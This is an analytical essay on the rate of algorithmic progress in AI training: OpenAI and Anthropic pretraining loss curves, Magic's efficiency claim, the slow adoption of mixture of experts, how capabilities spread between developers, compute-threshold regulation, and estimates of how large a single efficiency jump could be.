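OpenAI moved several years ahead of its trend in loss, but its scores on the indices did not jump in 2026. The difficulty of making AI more capable therefore did not fall as much as the difficulty of reducing loss.

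### Anthropic's smoother curve

Anthropic answered on December 4 by publishing its own losses. It used different test text from OpenAI, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable and not their levels. These are some of the values that 机器之心 lists:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
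| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then by roughly 0.026 a year up to Fable 5.2, about one and a half times as fast. Among the models released in 2026, most of the fall came late. The loss was 0.250 in April, 0.248 for Fable 5.1 in August, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2.

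The loss of Anthropic's unreleased models also fell quickly towards the end of the year, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, a rate of about 0.05 a year, but that period is short and includes only three models. Ending the curve with an unreleased model also makes it look steeper than it should, because the earlier models are plotted at their release dates, some time after Anthropic trained them. According to Techkoll, METR thought Anthropic's loss probably also fell faster in 2026, but that the change was less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never flattened.

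The contrast favours an explanation specific to OpenAI, such as a backlog at the company. A discovery that spread quickly through the industry should have bent both curves, and so should AI assistance available to both companies.

The speedup in Anthropic's capability scores, which came later than OpenAI's, may have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, dated the speedup to late 2025 and suggested that large-scale reinforcement learning had reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. The losses can't rule this out, because Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 yet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

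dprkay redrew METR's graph of the same index in several ways. The one that seemed most natural had a large step when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a step alone. dprkay also suspected that the apparent change might be noise, because the error bars are very large.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Faster growth in training compute does not seem to be the cause at Anthropic. dprkay quotes METR, which saw confidential records, as saying it was confident of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, many of them much less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*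 (2026).

Since the largest training runs in the industry had probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, this is good evidence that better methods can replace a great deal of compute. According to 机器之心's account of the reply, Kaplan went further and wrote that algorithmic progress had become the main source of capability gains, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. Both were also arguing about policy, because several laws use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold.

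The disclosure gives only a ceiling on compute for most models, so a company could raise its compute ninefold, from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, without exceeding it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, which also have the most striking scores, may have used more.

The total for a training run also leaves out a lot of computing, including what companies use for experiments and for generating training text. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because companies need it for both. As with distillation, the total doesn't count the computing used by any larger model that generated the training text.

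Nesov guessed from the shape of the loss curves that new pretraining techniques became available to Anthropic during 2026 and gave about a threefold gain in effective compute. Nesov thought Opus 5.5 probably used them and Fable 5.2 probably did not. A threefold gain is just enough to count as a jump if the compute needed for a given result was already halving every eight months, but not if methods were already improving tenfold a year. Nesov has no inside information, and the guess depends on assumptions about the size of each model.

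### Magic's tenfold claim

Magic, a startup that builds AI for programming, has published a training record that includes the compute used. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (Magic, 2026), the company claims that its training recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight models. It reports matching the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. Magic also reports that a run about ten times larger beat every open model the company tested.

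Magic measured loss in bits per byte, which avoids the problem with tokenizers. The test text included private code from Magic and other startups, and Magic removed any document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training text. It also asked another company, Fireworks, to check the results for the open models.

At an eight-month halving time, a tenfold gain equals 2.2 years of progress and a fiftyfold gain equals 3.8 years. Magic began with a few big bets, but its gain came from the combined effect of tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. The gain built up inside the company over nearly two years, from late 2024 until September 2026, but outsiders saw it on a single day, much as they did with OpenAI's losses.

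The comparison is also with other companies' models, not with the best existing methods. Magic could not test the pretrained versions of Claude or GPT, which are not public. Part of the ratio may come from different aims. Developers train on extra text to get models that are cheap to run, and Patel and Han put this excess at up to 100-fold for frontier models. A rival that trains only for the lowest loss per unit of compute would look more efficient even if it used identical methods.

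Magic's results vary widely with the text. Its gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 120-fold on computer science papers and 21-fold on mathematics papers. OpenAI's losses come from one codebase, so they can provide a figure for only one kind of text.

Magic's results also show how hard it is to translate OpenAI's losses into compute. On private code, Magic's loss fell by 18% over roughly the first hundredfold increase in compute, and by only 4% over the next tenfold. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. At the rate of Magic's first hundredfold increase, that would take about 56 times the effective compute, or about four years of algorithmic progress. At the slower rate of the next tenfold, it would take about 18,000 times, or more than nine years of progress. Neither number is an estimate for OpenAI, because its models and test text are different.

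## How quickly does a new method take effect, and who can use it?

A new pretraining method usually takes months to reach a released model, and wide adoption can take years. Mixture of experts, for example, took about eight years to go from a promising experiment to the usual choice. Methods that work on an existing model can take effect within hours. With both kinds of method, the developers with the most compute tend to reach new abilities first.

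### From a small test to a released model

Developers test an idea on small models, then on larger ones, before risking a full training run on it. According to an Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, promising results at the company go to the people who decide on the big runs, who want to reduce uncertainty before committing the compute.

This testing takes more compute than one might expect. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run as the last step, after running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that companies never release. Media reports summarised by Epoch AI indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

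The Chinese company DeepSeek documented its V3 model well enough to show how long some of the stages took. In August 2024, *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* described a new training technique and tests of it on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek then used the technique in V3, a 671-billion-parameter model released that December. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, 74 times as many as it used for the larger test model.

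DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip time for each stage. The last column assumes that every stage used the whole cluster of 2,048 chips.

| Stage | Chip hours | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 54 days |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 2.4 hours |

V3's full training run must have begun by about the end of October, roughly two months after the paper appeared. Other parts of the design took longer, because DeepSeek had first tried them in its previous model, V2. The table also leaves out earlier research and the training of R1, whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate.

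Small tests can delay a method whose gain grows with scale, because they understate its value. A discovery may also have to wait for the next training run. If a developer fixes the method at the start, a longer run provides more compute but uses older methods. Suppose methods improve by a factor of g each year and the run must end on a fixed date. Its effective compute is then proportional to L × g^(−L), where L is its length in years, and the best length is:

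L = 1 / ln g

A training run can usefully last about a year if methods improve 2.8-fold annually, but only five months if they improve tenfold. Faster progress therefore favours shorter runs, so new methods come into use sooner. Epoch AI accounts for progress in both hardware and software when it estimates this limit.

### Why mixture of experts took so long

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some blocks of the network with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The model can then have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

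The mixture-of-experts idea dates from 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made it work in a large language model by placing a layer of experts between two LSTM layers. After the same number of passes through the training text, the large model that used the least computation beat the best published result with 6% of the arithmetic per token. Chip time fell less, about eightfold, partly because the chips ran less efficiently. An eightfold reduction still equals two years of progress if the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months.

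Shazeer and colleagues faced several engineering problems. Chips are efficient only when they process many tokens together, but if the router sends each token to 4 of 256 experts, a batch of 1,024 tokens gives each expert only 16 on average. The researchers combined batches from many chips so that each expert received more tokens. The experts sat on different chips, so data had to cross a network that was far slower than the chips' arithmetic. Larger experts helped because they did more computation on each piece of data they received. The router also tended to send more tokens to a few experts, which then learned faster and received even more. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for uneven use.

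The transformer appeared later in 2017, and most developers focused on scaling up dense versions of it. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, thought the success of these dense models had reduced the motivation to try mixture of experts, which was also complicated, hard to train and slowed by communication between chips. They simplified the method by sending each token to a single expert, although earlier researchers had thought the router could not learn with fewer than two. Low-precision arithmetic made training fail, so they used higher precision only inside the router, which kept training stable with almost no loss of speed.

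Fedus and colleagues pretrained their models up to seven times as fast as comparable dense models, and four times as fast as the largest dense model they tested. But the version that did the most arithmetic per token was still sometimes unstable, and they did not complete its planned training.

Stability still mattered three years later. Mistral had released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in 2023 (youngju.dev, 2026). But in July 2024 Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3 "to maximize training stability", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a failed run would have been very expensive.

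DeepSeek finished pretraining V3 later that year without having to go back to an earlier saved version. Its engineers had chips exchange data while they calculated, which hid most of the communication time. They also relied mainly on the technique from the August paper instead of the old penalty, which could make the model worse at predicting text. The technique adds an adjustable number to each expert's score in the router, lowering that number when the expert has too many tokens and raising it when the expert has too few. In one small test, this cut the load on the busiest expert from 94% above average to 3% above, with no loss of accuracy.

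Meta switched to mixture of experts with Llama 4 in 2025 (*Evolution of Meta's LLaMA models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models*, 2025). Raschka lists DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, MiniMax and OpenAI's GPT-OSS among the model families that now use it. Companies that keep their designs secret may have adopted it earlier.

If every developer had obtained a four- to sevenfold gain within a few months of the 2017 paper, it would have been a jump of 16 to 22 months of progress. Spread over eight years, the same gain adds about 19% to 28% a year. The delay arose partly because the method was unfinished, and researchers still had to find ways around each obstacle. The 2017 paper therefore lowered recalcitrance less than the eventual gain suggests.

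### Methods that work on existing models

Some improvements need no new pretraining. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such methods in 2023 and sorted them into five types. They calculated most of the gains from other researchers' published results. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

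| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding (software that organises the model's work) | An agent that tries several approaches | Over 10 on programming | None | 80× |
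| Choosing among answers | A second model rates 100 attempts | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Better data | Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1× |

Most of the methods produced gains of more than fivefold, and the one-time compute they required was typically less than 1% of that used in the original training. A fivefold gain equals about a year and a half of algorithmic progress, but these gains applied to particular tests. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure and did not know how large the combined gain would be.

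The survey predates reasoning training, and newer measurements mostly use test scores instead of compute-equivalent gains. In one of the clearest, the gain from DeepSeek's V3 to R1 equalled about ten months of overall progress at the rate before April 2024. Epoch AI cautioned that developers adopted reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more compute per answer at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate across the industry.

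Using more compute per task is one way to improve an existing model. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, points out that some recent models keep improving as compute per task rises well beyond the most they used in training. Someone with a large budget could therefore get abilities from a released model that its developer never saw. Tillman expects this to speed up the most impressive advances and to make testing for dangerous abilities much harder.

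These methods allow the most abrupt changes because the pretrained model, which takes most of the compute, already exists. If pretraining took 90 days, a method that needs 1% as much compute would take about 22 hours on the same cluster, and one that needs 0.01% would take about 13 minutes. A new prompt works immediately on every copy of the model. As with reasoning training, the existing models are part of the compute overhang.

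These methods are also affordable for many more people. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. They suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, in case a later method raises it to that level.

A method that is quick to apply can still be slow to develop, as the long gap between STaR and o1 shows. Many of the surveyed methods worked only on sufficiently large models.

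### Who benefits first?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to better algorithms and cheaper hardware. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the largest developers can reach levels that nobody has reached before.

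Suppose a large developer can spend 10^26 FLOP on a training run and a small one can spend 10^24. The large developer finds a method that makes training ten times as efficient, and the method leaks after a year. Leaving aside other progress and the time needed for training, their effective compute changes as follows:

| | Before the discovery | After the discovery | After the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
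| Large developer | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Small developer | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Large developer's advantage | 100× | 1,000× | 100× |

The large developer can immediately achieve an ability that used to require 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The small developer has to wait a year for the leak, and then gains only abilities that used to require up to 10^25 FLOP. Each developer gains the equivalent of 2.2 years of progress, so the leak only restores the original gap between them. If methods then improve 2.8-fold a year for both, the small developer needs another 2.2 years to match what the large one could do before the discovery.

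Pilz and colleagues first assumed that everyone gets new methods at the same time, then considered what happens when they do not. Leading developers have become reluctant to publish, so their methods spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. The small developer may also benefit less from a method whose gain grows with scale. If it gains only threefold from the leaked method, the large developer keeps an advantage of more than 300-fold.

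Small developers can catch up when better performance stops being useful. Classifiers for handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now brings little advantage. Small developers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers or download models that others release. That helps explain why Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become widely available in less than a year, sooner than the example suggests.

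### Rules based on training compute

California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). A fixed threshold becomes less strict as methods improve. After the tenfold discovery in the example, a developer could match an old model that took 10^26 FLOP with only 10^25, well below the threshold. This is already a concern, because McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

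Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed in June that US rules should apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

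The tenfold reduction offsets 2.2 years of progress if methods improve 2.8-fold a year, or one year if they improve tenfold a year. A single jump could cancel the whole reduction. Anthropic's framework recommends reviewing the criteria at least once a year.

The main argument for keeping compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before starting it, whereas ability can't be tested until there is a model. The performance effect also means that the largest users of compute will usually be the first to encounter new dangers. Pilz and colleagues concluded that overseeing these users would address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

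Better measures are not ready to replace compute. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that an OpenAI proposal for governing frontier AI depended on measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that mostly do not exist yet. Pretraining loss is easier to measure, and a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought it was a much better basis than compute alone for pacing AI development. But a limit on loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning, such as those between GPT-4o and o3.

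The case for measuring capability is strongest for improvements to existing models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses 1% more compute to add a method that helps as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. The total is about 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP, still under California's threshold, but on the tasks the method helps with, the model performs like one trained with 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The total also leaves out any extra compute users spend on each answer. Anthropic accepts in its framework that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

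International agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters have the same weakness. backslashN gave the example of Plan A, a proposal to publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. For instance, if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since improved threefold, an equally capable model would still take 10^26 FLOP.

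Regulators can still use a compute threshold as a first filter to choose which models need capability tests, as long as they lower it when methods improve. This would not cover the small developer in the example, who stays below 10^25 FLOP even after the leak and might also be too small to meet Anthropic's financial criteria. For dangers that spread this way, both Pilz and colleagues and Anthropic recommend strengthening society's defences, such as protection against cyberattacks. Anthropic warns that some of these defences take years to build, much longer than a leaked method would take to spread.

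## How large could a single jump be?

No proved limit rules out a discovery that makes training a hundred times as efficient, which would equal 4.4 years of algorithmic progress if the compute needed halves every eight months. The proved limits are that no method can predict text perfectly and that speeding up one stage of training can't save more compute than that stage uses. Measured savings from particular techniques are mostly well below a hundredfold. Estimates of the total possible improvement are guesses, ranging from none to a factor of 10^15.

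A single discovery might also achieve only part of the total possible improvement. A thousandfold improvement in efficiency might come from one idea, or from ten ideas that each double efficiency.

### A lifetime of computation in the brain

If a brain learns with much less computation than a training run uses, much better methods must be possible. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance. The main method adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's cells and connections closely enough to do the same tasks. It gave a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, and Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough.

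Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. The table compares a brain's computation over that time with a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Brain, FLOP per second | Brain, FLOP in 30 years | Training run compared with brain | Years of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10,000× | 8.9 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100× | 4.4 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 1× | 0 |

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Using that run for comparison makes all three ratios five times as large.

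The range reflects how little anyone knows about the brain. Carlsmith stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus, and put the chance that matching a brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second at less than 10%. If it does, today's training would already be at least 10,000 times as efficient as a brain. Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run a mind that has already learned. The table assumes that a brain needs no extra computation to learn, whereas training an AI system takes far more computation than using it once.

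The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's starting structure over hundreds of millions of years. Developers might have to do a lot of searching to find an equally good starting point. But they would need that search only to make the discovery, not to use it, just as they don't have to reinvent the transformer for each training run.

The ratio also leaves out how much more a language model knows than a person. No person has read about every branch of medicine and law in dozens of languages. If a person would need 100 lifetimes to learn what a model learns from 10^26 FLOP, the central estimate of a hundredfold gap disappears. On the other hand, people can do things that the model can't, and the ratio doesn't account for those either.

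Finally, a brain need not be the best possible learner. Carlsmith's figures describe computing power that would probably be enough, not the minimum. People also spend only a small part of their lives studying, and their brains have to run on the energy from food.

### The gap in data

People also seem to learn from far less data than frontier models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimated that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He called this a nearly million-fold difference, which is the upper end of the range his figures give. At 10 trillion tokens, the difference would be 50,000-fold.

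The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts:

| What is counted | Person | Model | Model's data compared with person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by adulthood (Dwarkesh Patel) | 200 million tokens | 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 50,000× to 1,000,000× |
| Words by age 13, against Llama 3 | 100 million words | 15 trillion tokens | 150,000× |
| Words and sensory data by adulthood (Dwarkesh Patel) | Tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | About 1,000× |
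| Information from the eyes by age 12, against text | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | 0.07× |

The second row uses figures from *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). The last row comes from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay arguing that most of the gap comes from an unfair comparison. The essay multiplies a million nerve fibres by 10 bits a second and 200 million waking seconds, then adds a fifth for the second eye. By this estimate, a child receives about 15 times as much information as the largest open text collections contain.

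Byrnes replied that people who are born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else. He estimates that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, so most of that data can't be what makes people capable. Dwarkesh Patel makes the same argument. It is a strong objection to the last row of the table, but it doesn't show that people could become capable from words alone. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained language models on transcripts of what individual small children heard. The models did acceptably on grammar but worse on meaning and knowledge of the world, which a child could partly learn by other means.

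A second dispute is about what people know before they start a task. The essay describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. People finished the original in under 2 minutes but needed more than 20 for the altered version. This suggests that much of their apparent learning speed comes from earlier experience or from evolution. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, because the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings and goals for learning.

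Byrnes proposed a fairer test, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience, then 30 hours of driving practice, and then has to drive. He said no known algorithm could pass. The essay's author gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience, but agreed that some algorithmic ideas are still missing. Nobody has run either test, so how much of the gap a better algorithm could close remains a guess.

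### Saving data often costs compute

Making models larger would close little of the gap. In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, a developer who has balanced parameters N and data D for a fixed amount of compute has αA/N^α = βB/D^β. An infinitely large model would remove the term A/N^α altogether. The developer could then let the data term grow until the loss returned to its old level, and would need less data by a factor of:

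(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the Chinchilla paper's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5. Dwarkesh Patel rounds it to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The result holds only for models that follow this formula, so it limits the gain from increasing model size but not the gain from a new method.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured the gains from better training methods when data is limited but compute is not. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Dwarkesh Patel's figure for a person. Repeating the text or enlarging the model eventually raised the loss, because the model memorised its training text. A penalty on large parameter values, up to 30 times as strong as usual, fixed this. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

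Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the limit to 3.27. Kim and colleagues estimated that combining this with larger models would match the ordinary recipe's best result with 5.17 times less data. In a separate test on mathematics text, averaging the predictions of models trained on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion, which they counted as a 17.5-fold saving in data.

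These savings require much more compute. Training eight models for 16 passes each through the text takes 128 times as much compute as training one model of the same size for a single pass. A developer with plenty of text and little compute would be worse off. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most remaining ways to save data also require more compute, because they involve generating synthetic text, replaying old experience or simulating what might happen next.

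Some methods save both data and compute. The essay cites work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a model on patterns from simple grid simulations. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. But in general the data gap can't be added to the compute gap, and a discovery that let models learn from a thousandth of the data might save no compute.

### Estimates of the total room

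Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could multiply effective compute by about 10^12. The estimate has two parts:

| Component | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up with the brain | 10^5 | A future model trained with 10^29 FLOP, against 10^24 for a person |
| Going beyond the brain | 10^4 to 10^10 | Better training data than people get, and better algorithms than evolution found |
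| Total | 10^9 to 10^15 | Midpoint 10^12 |

The midpoint equals 27 years of algorithmic progress at an eight-month halving time, or 12 years if methods improve tenfold a year. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a companion piece, gives about 10^13, but that figure is a variation on the same estimate, so it isn't independent support.

The first component is larger than the hundredfold gap in the brain comparison because Forethought used an extrapolated training run of 10^29 FLOP, for a model it called GPT-6. No known run has come close to that size. With Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the first component falls to 500 and the midpoint to about 5 × 10^9. These lower figures are better estimates only if a model like Grok 4 is as capable as a person. If it isn't, the old methods would need more compute to match a person, and the room for improvement is correspondingly larger.

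The second component is a judgement, and its low and high estimates differ by a factor of a million. Carlsmith's range for the brain would move the total by another factor of 100 in either direction. Forethought called the work a rough research note, had limited confidence in its methods, and pointed out that progress could slow long before reaching any physical limit.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the limit as very far away, but its baseline projection has training algorithms improving by only another thousandfold over about a decade. That is an average of twofold a year, and a quarter of the way to 10^12 on a logarithmic scale.

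### The share that one discovery could take

The largest past gain came from the transformer, which had an estimated 77-fold advantage at 2017 levels of compute. On a logarithmic scale, another discovery of that size would use up 94% of the remaining room for improvement if that room is a hundredfold, but only 16% if it is Forethought's 10^12.

The size of a single jump depends largely on whether the sample efficiency gap has one cause or several. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes it to prior knowledge, the brain's size, innate rewards and the ability to plan by imagining outcomes. If a 100,000-fold gap had five equal and independent causes, a discovery that removed one would bring a tenfold gain, or 2.2 years of progress. If Byrnes is right about a simple core algorithm, one discovery could close most of the gap.

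The writer Gwern suggested another single cause in *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, a proposal first recorded in April 2024 to train an extremely large network with very large adjustments at each step. The network would perform badly until late in training because it could not settle into memorising examples, but it would end up with a solution that generalises well, saving data and compute. Developers might easily have abandoned the method because it would look like a failure for most of the run, which is a reason to test it but not evidence that it works.

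Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that researchers did not have a strong grasp of the range of possible cognitive algorithms, or of how hard they should be to improve. Researchers still have no way to calculate how much of the remaining possible improvement could come from a single idea.

Gains can also overlap. Suppose 90% of training compute goes into passages that teach the model nothing new. A filter that removes those passages and a method that lets the model skip them during training would each make training ten times as efficient. Using both still gives a tenfold gain, because once the filter has removed the passages, there are none left to skip. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that undoing four changes together reduced training efficiency far less than their separate effects predicted. That test used only existing methods, so it can't show how much the gains from a new kind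 of algorithm would overlap with those from current ones.

### The floor under prediction

No algorithm can reduce pretraining loss to zero. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the proof, which starts from an exact identity:

expected loss = H(Y|X) + average divergence

H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next token Y that remains given the preceding text X. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it can't be negative. If a text contains the results of fair coin flips, for example, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.693 on each of them. More parameters and data reduce only the divergence. Giving the model more relevant context can lower H(Y|X), except where the uncertainty comes from differences in people's judgement.

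The floor provably exists, but researchers can only estimate its height. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from public models and estimates the floor at 0.593 bits per byte for passages with 512 bytes of context. The best model it tested, the pretrained version of Kimi K2, reached 0.638. If the estimate is right, even a perfect method could reduce that model's loss by only 7%.

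A small fall in loss can be equivalent to a large increase in compute. Suppose a discovery halved the removable part of Kimi K2's loss, which would lower the total by about 3.5%. With the Chinchilla exponents, the old method would need about 90 times as much compute to reach the same loss. With the exponent of 0.093 from the experiments on small transformers, it would need about 1,700 times as much. The floor limits how much better a model can predict text, but it doesn't limit the compute-equivalent gain, because the closer a model gets to the floor, the more compute it needs for the same improvement in prediction.

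Estimates of the floor also depend on the formula. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while a newer formula called Farseer gave one close to zero for the same kind of training. The paper favours a low floor partly because a long enough passage usually appears only once in the data, so only one continuation follows it. This is weak support, since other continuations might have been just as likely. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fitted scaling laws to models that handle both images and text, and also notes that such limits are sensitive to the data and formula used.

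The slope of the curve may also have a limit. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the rate at which more data lowers loss from two statistical properties of text. One is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more context, which does not depend on the architecture. If the derivation held for every possible learner, a new architecture could lower the curve but not make it steeper, so its data savings could not keep growing with scale as the transformer's compute savings do. Experiments support the theory for existing kinds of model, but they do not establish that it holds for kinds nobody has built.

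Models could become more capable even if their loss on text prediction could fall no further. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 was far more capable.

### Costs that a method leaves unchanged

A method that speeds up one part of a process leaves the cost of the rest. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

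Here p is the share of the original cost that the method affects, and s is how many times cheaper it makes that share.

| Share affected | Ten times cheaper | A hundred times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

At an eight-month halving time, a jump requires a 2.8-fold gain. By this formula, a method that saves only compute must affect at least 65% of the cost to count as a jump, even if it eliminates that part entirely. If methods are improving tenfold a year, it must affect at least 90%.

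According to DeepSeek's records, pretraining took 95.6% of the chip time for V3's full training run, so eliminating that time would have cut the total by a factor of about 22. Pretraining's share has since fallen at some companies. If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI implied for Grok 4, a method that improves only pretraining can at most double overall efficiency.

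The formula is proved, but it applies to the cost of reaching a fixed result. A developer could instead spend the savings on a much larger pretraining run and get a better model for the same money. Researchers would also work on reducing the cost of the stages that had become the most expensive. A bottleneck therefore limits the immediate saving more than it limits developers' progress over the following year.

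Memory and communication can be bottlenecks even when a model needs little arithmetic. Shazeer and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model cut arithmetic per token about seventeenfold, but chip time only eightfold. Carlsmith's estimates for the brain exclude such limits because they assume enough memory and fast enough connections. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

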